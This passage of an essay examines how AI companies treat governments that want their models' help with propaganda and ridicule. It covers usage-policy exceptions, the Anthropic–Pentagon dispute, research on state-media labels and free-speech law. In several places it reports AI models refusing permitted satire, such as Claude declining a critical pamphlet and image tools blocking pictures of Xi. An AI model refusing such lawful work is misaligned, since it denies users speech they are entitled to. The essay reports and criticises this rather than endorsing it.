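Anthropic closed a similar gap in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled through ownership from an unsupported jurisdiction, such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such places. The wording doesn't clearly cover an embassy, which has no shareholders, but an embassy's home government controls it completely, and Anthropic was worried about control. Anthropic's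 *Commercial Terms* require business customers to follow both its supported regions policy and its usage policy.

Anthropic gave security reasons for the change. It said authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that those companies could use Claude to build tools for hostile militaries or train competing models on its output. These reasons don't concern propaganda and would also apply if the embassy wanted help with a spreadsheet.

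These limits also make the companies' record of bans harder to interpret. Many of the users OpenAI banned for covert influence operations were probably in China or Russia, so it could have closed their accounts for their location alone, without showing that they had deceived anybody. OpenAI cited deception as the reason for the bans, and deception was probably what drew its attention. But a Chinese propaganda office that signed all its work would still have had no right to use ChatGPT from Beijing.

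### Governments that can negotiate

At the other extreme, Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers. Anthropic must first judge that the contract and its safeguards adequately address the potential harms. The clause doesn't list the eligible governments or the restrictions that can change. It also doesn't mention information operations or psychological operations, the military's terms for efforts to influence what people think and do. Nothing in the clause rules out an exception to the ban on fake personas for an army unit that does such work.

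Anthropic was more specific when it first offered such exceptions in 2024. *Expanding access to Claude for government* said selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including identifying other countries' covert influence campaigns. The company kept its other restrictions, among them those on disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations. A favoured government could clearly study covert influence but not practise it. However, those were the exceptions in 2024, and Anthropic has since loosened its terms for the American military.

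A government customer can also get a model that refuses fewer requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to let the agency use the model for its mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The change seems sensible because the agency had good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but it means Claude can answer a prompt from one customer that it would refuse from another.

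Anyone who wants to use OpenAI's services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence must first get OpenAI's review and approval. OpenAI may also grant a partner an exception to other rules, after considering who the partner is, what it proposes to do and what safeguards apply. The exception covers only that partner and that use.

Whether Norland's embassy would need approval depends on how OpenAI classifies the work. A cartoon about a trade quarrel is ordinary diplomacy, but if Norland put its seal on the same cartoon and dropped it as a leaflet over Sudmark's trenches, the purpose would obviously be national security. Norland would need permission for the leaflet even though it deceives nobody.

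Under its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI gives priority to partners who "share our values" and expects to work with the United States and its allies. It also considers democratic governance, human rights and oversight, so being an ally is not enough. OpenAI admits that some important American partners don't fit neatly into a framework based on democracy, and says that in those cases strategic alignment may be a factor but not the deciding one.

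The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. They don't mention propaganda or information or psychological operations, and they don't exclude military or intelligence operations as a category. A secret campaign to swing an election at home would conflict with their ban on circumventing elections, but it is much less clear whether they prohibit a covert campaign aimed at foreign soldiers.

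OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into something like case law, but it promises to share those precedents only within the company. The public may therefore never learn whether it approved or refused a signed wartime leaflet.

### What the Pentagon dispute shows

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use Claude for every lawful purpose. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, not propaganda, but it is the best available evidence of what happens when an AI company says no to a powerful government.

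The department had been using Claude Gov models under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 this policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The department wanted the remaining restrictions removed. Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's ban on disinformation campaigns was not one of the two restrictions it insisted on. This suggests, though Anthropic did not announce it, that the company was prepared to supply the department without that ban in the contract. The law and Claude's own training would then have been the main limits on covert influence. If this inference is right, the rule that would stop Norland from running a fake peace group in Sudmark was negotiable for the United States.

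Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose the government to sabotage or spying. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and he applied the label under two laws. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

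In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. But in September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to exclude a supplier whose restrictions might cause a military operation to fail.

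On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

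Both sides accepted that the department could choose another supplier. A company can therefore refuse a lawful government use, but doing so may be expensive. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Refusing to draw cartoons is probably less risky, since a missing cartoon is unlikely to make a military operation fail. But a company that has watched this dispute might still hesitate to refuse the White House something it would readily refuse Norland, because Norland can't threaten it with the Defense Production Act.

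The case also shows how little a supplier may know about how a government uses its model. *Brief of Petitioner* (Anthropic, 2026) says that once the department has deployed Claude in its operations, the company can't enforce its usage policy there or directly see how the department uses the model. If the contract allowed signed leaflets and forbade forged ones, Anthropic would have to trust the department to report which kind it was printing.

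OpenAI tried to keep more control. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows use for "all lawful purposes" but keeps the models in the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safeguards and has security-cleared staff involved. The agreement's three red lines concern mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The published terms don't specifically address information operations, whether openly attributed or covert. OpenAI's safeguards could still block a request, but the department could reply that the contract allows anything lawful.

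### Models that must protect their own state

Chinese companies work under nearly the opposite of a deception rule. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They forbid content that harms the country's image, incites subversion or endangers national security, and they require providers to uphold "core socialist values".

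These measures apply whether or not the source is hidden. If a user in Shanghai asks for a picture of Xi Jinping as a clockwork general, the provider has a legal reason to refuse even if the user plans to sign it. The rule on China's image gives the provider no such reason to refuse the same picture of President Trump. A Chinese ministry could therefore use a model to ridicule foreigners under the ministry's own name, while the same model may refuse to help Chinese citizens ridicule the ministry.

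Chinese law does not require American companies to protect Xi from criticism in the United States. But Midjourney blocked pictures of him, and in the Oversight Board's audit Claude refused to write a critical pamphlet. The effect was similar to that of a legal requirement. Even if Anthropic never intended to follow foreign censorship laws, that does not help a satirist who wants the pamphlet.

Regional limits make this worse. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products from China has encouraged the growth of models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. The Chinese government can use these domestic models to draw Trump, so the limits do it little harm. They do more harm to Chinese satirists, who at home can lawfully use only models that must protect their government's image.

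### Is unequal treatment justified?

Security is the best reason for treating governments differently. If Anthropic is right that a hostile state could use access to Claude to strengthen its military or copy the model, the company has good grounds to refuse that state access. Sanctions can be an even simpler reason, since a company has to obey them. Both reasons justify refusing a government as a customer, whatever it wants to make, so a company that relies on them should say that it doesn't serve the Iranian government, and not suggest that the embassy's song about a naval blockade was deceptive.

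A government's record on human rights is more relevant to ridicule. If Norland jailed its cartoonists and then asked an American company to help it mock Sudmark's president, it would be using a freedom it denies its citizens. Its record would matter even more if it wanted to mock an exiled journalist, because the journalist would have good reason to read the joke as a threat.

The companies don't apply this test consistently. OpenAI's list of supported countries includes Saudi Arabia, Eritrea, Turkmenistan and Afghanistan, whose governments have a reputation for not tolerating satire. OpenAI could reply that the list only lets people in those countries use its products and doesn't imply approval of their rulers. That is a fair answer, but then the list can't also be used to judge which governments deserve help with their propaganda. A government's bad record is a reason to look harder at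 who a particular cartoon could hurt, but it doesn't make the cartoon false.

Critics of unequal treatment can point to viewpoint bias. During the 2026 war, the American government could buy tools from leading American AI companies, while OpenAI's rules shut out users in Iran. If each government wanted to ridicule the other, only the American one could openly use ChatGPT to do it. The companies can answer that they are excluding a customer, not an opinion. A student in Ohio can ask ChatGPT for a cartoon mocking Trump even though an official in Tehran can't, and Iran's embassies reached enormous audiences anyway. This answer works only if ChatGPT gives the student the cartoon, because otherwise the company is suppressing the opinion too.

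Unequal treatment can also damage a company's credibility. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports exposing covert influence operations by China, Russia and Iran, and those reports are persuasive because they describe conduct that would be wrong for anyone. They would be much less persuasive if either company had quietly let the American military run fake personas abroad. The companies could say that democracies have courts and legislatures to restrain such operations, an idea OpenAI's principles rely on heavily, but an oversight committee in Washington doesn't protect a foreign reader who mistakes a fake persona for a real neighbour.

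Rules about which governments a company sells to need different treatment from rules about deception. A company can reasonably sell to Sudmark but not to Norland, provided it gives the real reason. It has a much weaker case for letting Sudmark deceive people in ways it would not allow Norland to, because the deception wrongs people in the same way whichever government does it.

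## Does knowing the source protect the audience?

Knowing that a government is behind a message protects some people against some messages, but not reliably. Rules against deception depend on that protection more than they seem to. They leave Norland's embassy free to publish its clockwork general partly because viewers can see the embassy's name and allow for its bias. To do that, viewers have to notice the name, understand what it implies and give the message less weight. In experiments, people have failed at each of these steps.

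### Broadcasters that persuade under their own names

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the assumption that knowing the source protects the audience concerns RT, the broadcaster that the Russian government founded in 2005. *Questioning More* (Carter and Carter, 2021) found that exposure to RT raised Americans' support for their country giving up its role as a cooperative global leader by 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect held across party lines and persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT.

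RT changed people's minds on some subjects, but it had no effect on their views of American domestic politics or the Russian government. Carter and Carter argue that foreign propaganda influences beliefs about foreign affairs more than beliefs about conditions at home. If they are right, the clockwork general should do less damage in Sudmark, where voters have watched their president for years, than in a distant country where few people know anything about him.

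In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader experiment. They randomly assigned more than 6,000 people in 19 countries on six continents to watch Chinese government videos, American government videos, some of each, or nature films. According to Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's*, the Chinese videos came from CGTN and the American ones from Voice of America and related networks such as Radio Free Europe.

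*Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco 2023) reports that 16 percent of people who saw only nature films preferred China's political system to America's, compared with 54 percent of those who watched the Chinese videos. The American videos raised support for the American system by only 8 points, perhaps because that support was already high. Europeans and North Americans were far less likely than Africans and Latin Americans to favour China, even after watching its videos.

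This experiment shows that openly state-run media can persuade people. It does not show whether naming the source weakens the effect, because the researchers did not compare videos that named the source with videos that hid it. The results do suggest why naming the source may offer little protection. In the group that saw only nature films, 43 percent thought China had a democratic political system, and 48 percent thought its citizens had a right to free speech. People who know that little about China can recognise CGTN as Chinese without knowing what it leaves out. Support for China also rose among people who saw American videos as well, though by less.

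### Labels that viewers miss

Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, got a more encouraging result from two online experiments in the United States, with 580 and 1,275 people. One group watched an RT video with no label, and another watched it with YouTube's notice that the Russian government funds RT. A third group saw the same notice inside the video frame for ten seconds at the start and end. A control group watched a nonpolitical video.

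The RT video in the second experiment accused elite news organisations of inventing stories about Russian interference. Without a label, it lowered viewers' trust in mainstream news by about 5 percent. YouTube's label, which sat below the video, partly offset this drop. When the label appeared inside the frame, viewers trusted mainstream news about as much as the control group did.

YouTube's label was weaker mainly because people missed it. Only 51 percent of viewers shown the label knew afterwards that RT was state-funded, compared with 64 percent of those who saw the notice in the frame. In the first experiment, when the label was still grey instead of blue, the figure was 36 percent.

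In *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025) tested a label that was even easier to miss. In May 2022 they showed 2,555 Americans true and false tweets from state media outlets. Some people saw the tweets with the small grey "state-affiliated media" tag that Twitter used at the time. On a four-point scale, people rated the accuracy of the false tweets at 1.92 on average without a tag and 1.96 with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Fact-check labels lowered the rating to 1.73. No more than 31 percent of people in any tag group correctly recalled what they had seen.

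Visibility therefore explains much of the disagreement between these two experiments, but it can't explain the result for RT. Carter and Carter disclosed who funded the broadcaster, and the effect persisted. One likely reason is the kind of message. Nassetta and Gross used videos about Russian interference in American elections, a subject in which Russia has an obvious stake, so a viewer who learns who funds RT has a specific reason to doubt what it reports. The case for America doing less abroad doesn't depend on trusting the source, so a viewer can know that it suits Russia and still find it sensible.

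The clockwork general cartoon is even less like testimony, because it makes no factual claim for viewers to disbelieve when they learn that Norland made it. Knowing the source might make the joke seem unfair to them, but they might also think it captures the president perfectly. Disclosing the source is likely to protect audiences more against a lie, such as the Voice of America's denial about the Bay of Pigs, than against ridicule.

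Whether a label protects people also depends on what they think of the government. Betzer and colleagues note that labels on Facebook worked better for a country that users disliked, and that tags made posts from democracies' state media seem more accurate. In their own data, the tag seemed to make false tweets more believable to people who already trusted state media. Norland's seal might therefore put off people in Sudmark who dislike Norland but reassure those who like it.

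Labels may slow the spread of propaganda even where they don't change what people believe. After Facebook began labelling Russian and Chinese state-controlled pages in June 2020, users shared the labelled posts 34 percent less and liked them 46 percent less, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Labeling Facebook accounts as state media results in reduced engagement*. Those figures compare engagement before and after the change, so other events that summer may have contributed. But in a randomised trial with real Russian propaganda, the RAND Corporation also found that labelling made some groups of participants less willing to "like" the material (*Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark*).

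### Official voices and friendlier ones

The best evidence that an official voice can hurt a message comes from *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026). Two of the three researchers were among those who had found Chinese state media so persuasive. They built a working copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes each. Some participants had feeds that included videos from Chinese state accounts, among them CGTN and China's embassy in the United States. Others had feeds that included videos by influencers who praised China but had no explicit tie to its government. A third group saw neither kind of video.

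Most participants could skip videos, as on the real app. Among them, the state accounts lowered favourability towards China by 0.09 on a four-point scale, while the influencers raised it by 0.21. A smaller group had to watch every video in full. In that group, the influencers raised favourability by 0.17 and the state accounts again lowered it by 0.09, though with fewer people that fall could have been chance. The state videos also left viewers angrier than the control group.

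This result suggests that people discount a government they can identify, but it doesn't prove it, because the two sets of videos were very different. The influencers mostly showed off electric cars, fast trains and modern cities, while the state accounts often criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power. Incerti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the message. They also warned every participant beforehand that some content might come from the Chinese government, and the influencers still persuaded people.

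Differences in content and audience may also explain why state media succeeded in the 19-country experiment and failed on the imitation TikTok. The videos in the 19-country experiment presented China as stable, competent and growing, and most viewers were not American. The videos on the imitation TikTok showed Americans a rival criticising their country. Ridicule of a foreign leader is more like the second set, which suggests that an embassy's signature may make it less persuasive, at least among the leader's own citizens.

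Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, studied a less open arrangement. The owner of the China Times, a Taiwanese media group, has large business interests in mainland China, and investigations have found that Beijing subsidises the group. In the weeks before Taiwan's 2020 election, Kao gave participants incentives to read the group's political news and tracked what they read. After two weeks, 15.9 percent of those who had not intended to vote for Beijing's preferred candidate had measurably shifted their preference.

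The shift came mainly from voters who had no party or were already friendly to China. Among sceptics, the coverage seems to have backfired. The China Times hides some of its ties to Beijing but not its leanings. Its reputation as the most pro-Beijing of Taiwan's major outlets did not protect undecided voters. Kao did not test what would have happened if the paper had carried the Chinese government's name, but China presumably prefers indirect ownership because it expects to persuade more people that way.

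### Does it help to know that AI made it?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested AI disclosure by itself. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and didn't mention an author to the rest. On average, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

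About nine in ten readers believed the label they saw, but the labels didn't significantly affect how far readers changed their minds. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, and the margin of error makes an effect of more than about two points in either direction unlikely. Older people were a partial exception, because messages with the AI label persuaded them about three points less than messages with the human label.

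Gallegos and colleagues chose subjects on which few people had firm opinions and used factual, logical messages. More emotional material might produce a different result. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports mixed findings. In one experiment, people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author rather than a human, especially a human expert.

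These experiments concern who wrote an argument. Viewers who saw an AI label on Norland's realistic video of the weeping president would also learn that the scene never took place. That makes the label more like a fact-check, which did reduce belief when Betzer and colleagues tested it.

Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a state-backed propaganda site before and after it adopted generative AI. They found that it published more afterward and that its articles remained about as persuasive. The site concealed who was behind it, but a ministry that signed its work could also produce more for the same money.

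### Obvious and hidden uses of AI

Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, question whether deception is even the main reason people use AI for political persuasion. They interviewed people who make such material in India and people who try to counter it in Taiwan. They then classified the material by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and by whether it promotes somebody or attacks them. Norland could produce all four combinations:

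| | Promotional | Derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | A cartoon of Norland's prime minister as a superhero | Sudmark's president as a clockwork general |
| Hidden | A realistic fake of the prime minister rescuing flood victims | The realistic video of Sudmark's president weeping |

The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, not deceive them. They often made their use of AI obvious on purpose because that reduced their legal and reputational risks. A government that wants to avoid those risks has good reason to choose attacks that are obviously made with AI, which rules against deception mostly don't cover.

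The taxonomy doesn't cover who is speaking. Norland could publish any of the four types under its own seal or through its fake peace group, Sudmark Mothers for Peace.

### Do people discount jokes?

People can discount a joke without thinking about its source. In *All Joking Aside* (2007), the communication researchers Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne studied humorous messages about serious issues. They found that people paid close attention to the humour but tended to dismiss it as only a joke, which limited its immediate effect on their opinions. They also found signs that some of the effect appeared later. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, in which people remember the point of a message after forgetting why they dismissed it.

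The signature on signed ridicule could fade from memory in the same way. A Sudmark voter may scoff at the cartoon at first because it comes from Norland's embassy, but a month later may remember only the key in the president's back. Most of the experiments on state media could not have detected this fading because participants answered questions right after watching.

Official humour also has to entertain, and there is reason to doubt that it usually does. In *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu (2025) analysed seven million posts from 96 Chinese state-owned media accounts between 2009 and 2023, and ran two large experiments. The accounts increasingly put political messages into entertainment formats, but this did not increase engagement or strengthen people's emotional attachment to the government, and it alienated serious readers. Entertainment includes much more than satire,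 though, and these accounts addressed people in China. The Iranian embassies that mocked President Trump reached an enormous foreign audience, although nobody has shown how many minds they changed.

An influencer video in which a Chinese performer sits in a Starbucks, imitates Donald Trump and eats a persimmon cake is a little evidence about the effect of mocking a leader. It ranked among the 15 videos with the most positive estimated effects on American views of China, at 0.27 points on a four-point scale. Incerti and colleagues warn that they can't isolate each video's effect, because people watched several. The state video estimated to be the most damaging showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road, which is another reason to treat these rankings as weak evidence.

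### Ridicule as a show of strength

A government may not need anyone to believe its propaganda. The political scientist Haifeng Huang has argued that crude propaganda can work as a signal of power. Citizens may see through a ridiculous slogan, but they also see that the state has the resources to put it everywhere and doesn't care whether they laugh, which may make them hesitate to oppose it. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang found that heavy-handed propaganda in China could discourage dissent, but it also worsened people's opinion of the regime.

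If Huang is right, disclosing the source strengthens the propaganda's effect. The state has to identify itself because an anonymous boast doesn't demonstrate anybody's power. A rule against deception treats disclosure as a safeguard, even though disclosure helps this kind of propaganda intimidate its audience.

Huang was writing about governments and their own citizens, so the argument applies less well to an embassy's cartoon. Norland can't arrest people in Sudmark, so they learn little about what Norland could do to them from a drawing of their president, unless Norland's troops are massing at the border. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong fits the argument better because the government that mocked her was also prosecuting her. Other protesters could see what might happen to them, whether or not they believed she had cried.

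Foreign criticism can even help its target. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones ran an experiment in which Chinese citizens could say whether they preferred to read American criticism of China's COVID-19 policies. Less nationalist people were more likely to choose it. The criticism did not change the views of those who chose to read it, but it raised support for the Chinese government among some of those who had not chosen it. Norland's embassy might therefore increase support for Sudmark's president if it made sure that everyone in Sudmark saw the cartoon.

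### When the name comes off

Attribution only informs people who see it, and copies often omit it. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024), a group that tracks foreign interference, found RT articles on websites aimed at readers from Iraq to Ethiopia to New Zealand, often with no indication of their source. In the European Union, which had banned RT, search results effectively excluded RT's own site but still contained more than 3,000 links, on 316 domains, to identical or nearly identical copies of its articles.

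Some of this copying is deliberate. Nassetta and Gross describe earlier research on RT articles that passed through a chain of websites until they looked like an American outlet's own reporting. Anthropic's investigators found Russian state media workers using similar chains. A state can therefore publish something under its own name and still benefit from readers who find it elsewhere with that name removed.

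Pictures are even easier to separate from their source, since anyone can crop a screenshot. People can also credit a copy to the wrong source, as GB News did when it attributed one of Explosive Media's Lego-style videos to Iranian state television. If a teenager in Sudmark cuts the embassy's name off the drawing of the clockwork general and posts it as a joke, Norland hasn't deceived anyone. But viewers see the same picture they would if Norland sent out the cropped version itself, which would be a covert operation.

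This weakens the case for relying on an account's name to inform the audience. The problem is smaller for the clockwork general cartoon than for the weeping video, because viewers who don't know who made the cartoon can still tell it's a cartoon, and miss only the chance to ask why Norland wanted them to laugh.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments compares the same piece of official ridicule with and without the government's name on it. Researchers could make this comparison without much difficulty by showing the clockwork general to people in Sudmark and in a country with no stake in the quarrel. Some would see the drawing with the embassy's seal, some with a local newspaper cartoonist's name, some with the fake peace group's name, and the rest with no name. The researchers could then ask what people thought of the president and of Norland, and ask again a month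 later, when many would have forgotten who published the drawing.

Going by the existing evidence, the seal would probably make the cartoon less effective among people in Sudmark who already disliked Norland, and might increase their support for the president. It would probably make little difference to neutral viewers abroad, many of whom wouldn't notice it. The results might also depend on how people came across the cartoon. Shen (2025), in *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China*, found across six experiments that propaganda affects people differently depending on whether they choose to look at it. Embassies can't force anyone to look at their jokes, so experiments with forced exposure may give a misleading picture of how well those jokes work.

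Even that experiment would leave out part of what matters. The studies of state media mostly measured changes in the audience's opinions, not harm to the person a government singles out. A change of opinion isn't evidence of deception, because honest arguments, advertisements and newspaper cartoons also change opinions. Someone who thinks less of the president after seeing the clockwork general may have been misled or may have noticed something true about him, and a survey would record the same answer in either case.

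## Does free expression protect a government's own speech?

Free expression protects a government's speech much less than a citizen's, and mostly for the audience's sake. Under American law, Norland's embassy probably has no free-speech right to publish its clockwork general, but Americans may have a right to see it. Arguments about official ridicule often confuse four claims that belong to different people.

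| Claim | Who holds it | Whom it restrains | What it means for the embassy's cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right to speak | People and private groups; a government merely has the power to speak | Governments | Norland may publish, but can't plead free speech against a law |
| The right to hear | The audience | Governments that would block the message | A government needs a good reason to keep the cartoon from its people |
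| The right to mock | Citizens | Governments, and public figures who sue | This protects a Sudmark newspaper cartoonist, not the embassy |
| The right to refuse | The AI company | Governments that would force it to help | The company may decline to draw it |

None of these entitles the embassy to an AI company's help.

### The state may speak, but not as of right

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting private speech but, under the government speech doctrine, doesn't limit what the government itself says. The leading case is *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009, reproduced by Justia). Summum, a religious organisation, sued a Utah city for refusing to add a monument to its Seven Aphorisms to a park that already contained a donated Ten Commandments monument. The Supreme Court ruled for the city, reasoning that the permanent monuments were the city's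 own speech, even though private donors had given most of them, and that a government may choose which views to express.

The Court found it hard to imagine how a government could function without the freedom to choose which views it expresses. A health department, for example, could hardly campaign against smoking if it had to give equal time to arguments for smoking.

But a government department can't use this freedom as a defense against the law. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in an earlier case, *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), that the First Amendment protects the press from government interference and "confers no analogous protection on the Government". If Congress forbade the State Department to publish cartoons of foreign leaders, the department couldn't defend them as free speech. Officials do keep their own rights as individuals. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the Supreme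 Court treated an official's social media activity as the state's only if the official had authority to speak for the state and purported to use it. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a president's joke on a personal account is official or private speech.

The *Summum* opinion names some limits on government speech. Officials must obey other laws, they may not establish a religion, and voters can replace them if they dislike what they hear. Voters are a real check on the White House when it posts a doctored photograph of an American, but not on Norland's embassy, because the people of Sudmark can't vote Norland's government out.

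Justice David Souter, who agreed with the result in *Summum*, would have applied the government speech doctrine only where a reasonable and fully informed observer would recognise the speech as the government's. Under that test, a government would keep the doctrine's benefit if it put its name to its speech, but lose it if it spoke through a fake citizens' group.

### Official lies and threats

Helen Norton, an American law professor, accepts that governments have to speak but argues that the Constitution limits what they may do with words. In *The Government's Speech and the Constitution* (2019), she considers how the government's speech affects people and why the government chose it. When an official lie or threat coerces or punishes someone as effectively as a law would, Norton thinks courts should treat it as a constitutional violation. Her concerns include lies that trick people out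 of their rights and threats that frighten critics into silence.

Norton's approach helps in assessing the White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong. Norton would ask how the false tears in the picture affected a woman whom the same government was prosecuting, and whether officials meant to punish her for protesting. Under a rule about attribution, the only question would be whether the White House signed the post.

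American courts have accepted the part of this argument that concerns threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered claims that a New York official had pressed insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The Court held unanimously that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use the state's power to punish or suppress its speech. Courts have been much slower to treat ordinary official lies as unconstitutional. One reason for caution is that judges would have to decide which political statements were true, often during a political fight.

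Victims of official lies have limited legal remedies. Congress lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of wrong, but it has kept the government's immunity from claims of libel and slander. Foreign states generally have similar immunity in American courts. If Norland's embassy in Washington signed a statement falsely accusing someone of emptying a pension fund, the victim would know who was responsible but might still be unable to win damages. A newspaper that printed the same accusation would not have this immunity.

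### Foreign propaganda and the right to hear it

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold certain unsealed foreign mail and deliver it only if the addressee asked for it. The law covered material that the Treasury had classified as "communist political propaganda", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Corliss Lamont, an American writer and publisher, sued after officials held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him.

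The Court struck the law down because it forced people to make an official request before they could read their mail, and many would hesitate to ask for something the government had condemned. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* describes *Lamont* as the first case to hold definitively that the First Amendment protects listeners independently of any right of the speaker. This matters for foreign propaganda because Lamont had a right to read what a government in Beijing published, even though that government may have no First Amendment rights.

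Congress may still require foreign propagandists to identify themselves. *Meese v. Keene*, a 1987 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned Barry Keene, a California state senator who wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The Foreign Agents Registration Act classified the films as "political propaganda" and required the distributor to label them. The government's lawyer told the Court that the label disclosed who had distributed the films and for which foreign sponsor, but did not use the word "propaganda". Keene feared that voters would think less of him for showing films that the law called "political propaganda".

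The Court upheld the law by five votes to three. It considered the statutory term neutral and found no evidence that public misunderstanding had kept many foreign films from being shown. It also used Keene's free-speech argument against him, objecting that the lower court, by barring the government from calling the films propaganda, had withheld information on the "paternalistic assumption" that the public would misuse it. Three justices thought the majority had underestimated how much the word stigmatises a film. Congress seems to have come to agree with them, because in 1995 it replaced "political propaganda" in the Act with "informational materials".

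*Lamont* and *Meese* are consistent. The American government may tell people that a film comes from Canada, but it may not make them ask permission to watch it. The Court avoided a harder version of the question in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. It relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data, not the fear that China would secretly influence what they saw. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this restraint, writing that what one person calls "covert content manipulation" another calls "editorial discretion".

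All these cases restrain governments. *Lamont* stopped the Post Office from withholding the *Peking Review*, but it didn't require a private printer to print it. If an AI company won't draw the clockwork general, Norland can still hire an illustrator, and everyone else can still look at the result.

### The citizen's right to mock

American law strongly protects ridicule of public figures. In 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, published a fake advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a famous evangelist, described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. The magazine labeled it a parody, not to be taken seriously, in small print at the bottom. A jury found that nobody could reasonably believe the advertisement, but awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress.

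The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). A public figure who sues over a parody has to show that it contained a false statement of fact, and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It isn't enough to show that the parody was outrageous or that the publisher wanted to hurt its target. The Court observed that political cartoons are often "slashing and one-sided", and that jurors asked to judge outrageousness would be tempted to punish opinions they disliked.

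This reasoning would easily protect a private citizen who drew the president of the United States as a clockwork general, and using AI to make the picture doesn't seem to change that. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after a man who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris sued.

European law also protects rude jokes about presidents. In 2008 a Frenchman, Hervé Eon, held up a placard telling President Nicolas Sarkozy to get lost, in the crude words Sarkozy had used to a member of the public a few months earlier. A French court fined him 30 euros, suspended. In *Eon v. France* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that even this small penalty violated his freedom of expression, because punishing such conduct could discourage satire on matters of public interest.

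The UN committee that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights takes a similar view. Its General Comment 34 (2011) says heads of state are legitimate targets of criticism and expresses concern about laws against insulting them. Google's model cited laws of this kind when it declined to mock a ruler in the Oversight Board's audit. A company that follows such laws abroad, or applies them to users who aren't subject to them, restricts the kind of speech that free-expression law protects most strongly.

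In all these examples, a private person or publisher faced punishment for mocking someone prominent. None of the courts had to decide whether a ministry could claim the same protection.

### May an AI company refuse?

In the United States, a company that declines to draw a cartoon doesn't violate the First Amendment, because it restrains the government. The Supreme Court applied this principle to a private operator of public-access television in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A contract or another law, such as one against discrimination, could still require a company to serve a customer.

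It is harder to say whether a government could force an AI company to help. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) offers some support for a right to refuse. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting the ability of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for more analysis, but the majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A state can't override those choices just because it prefers a different balance of views.

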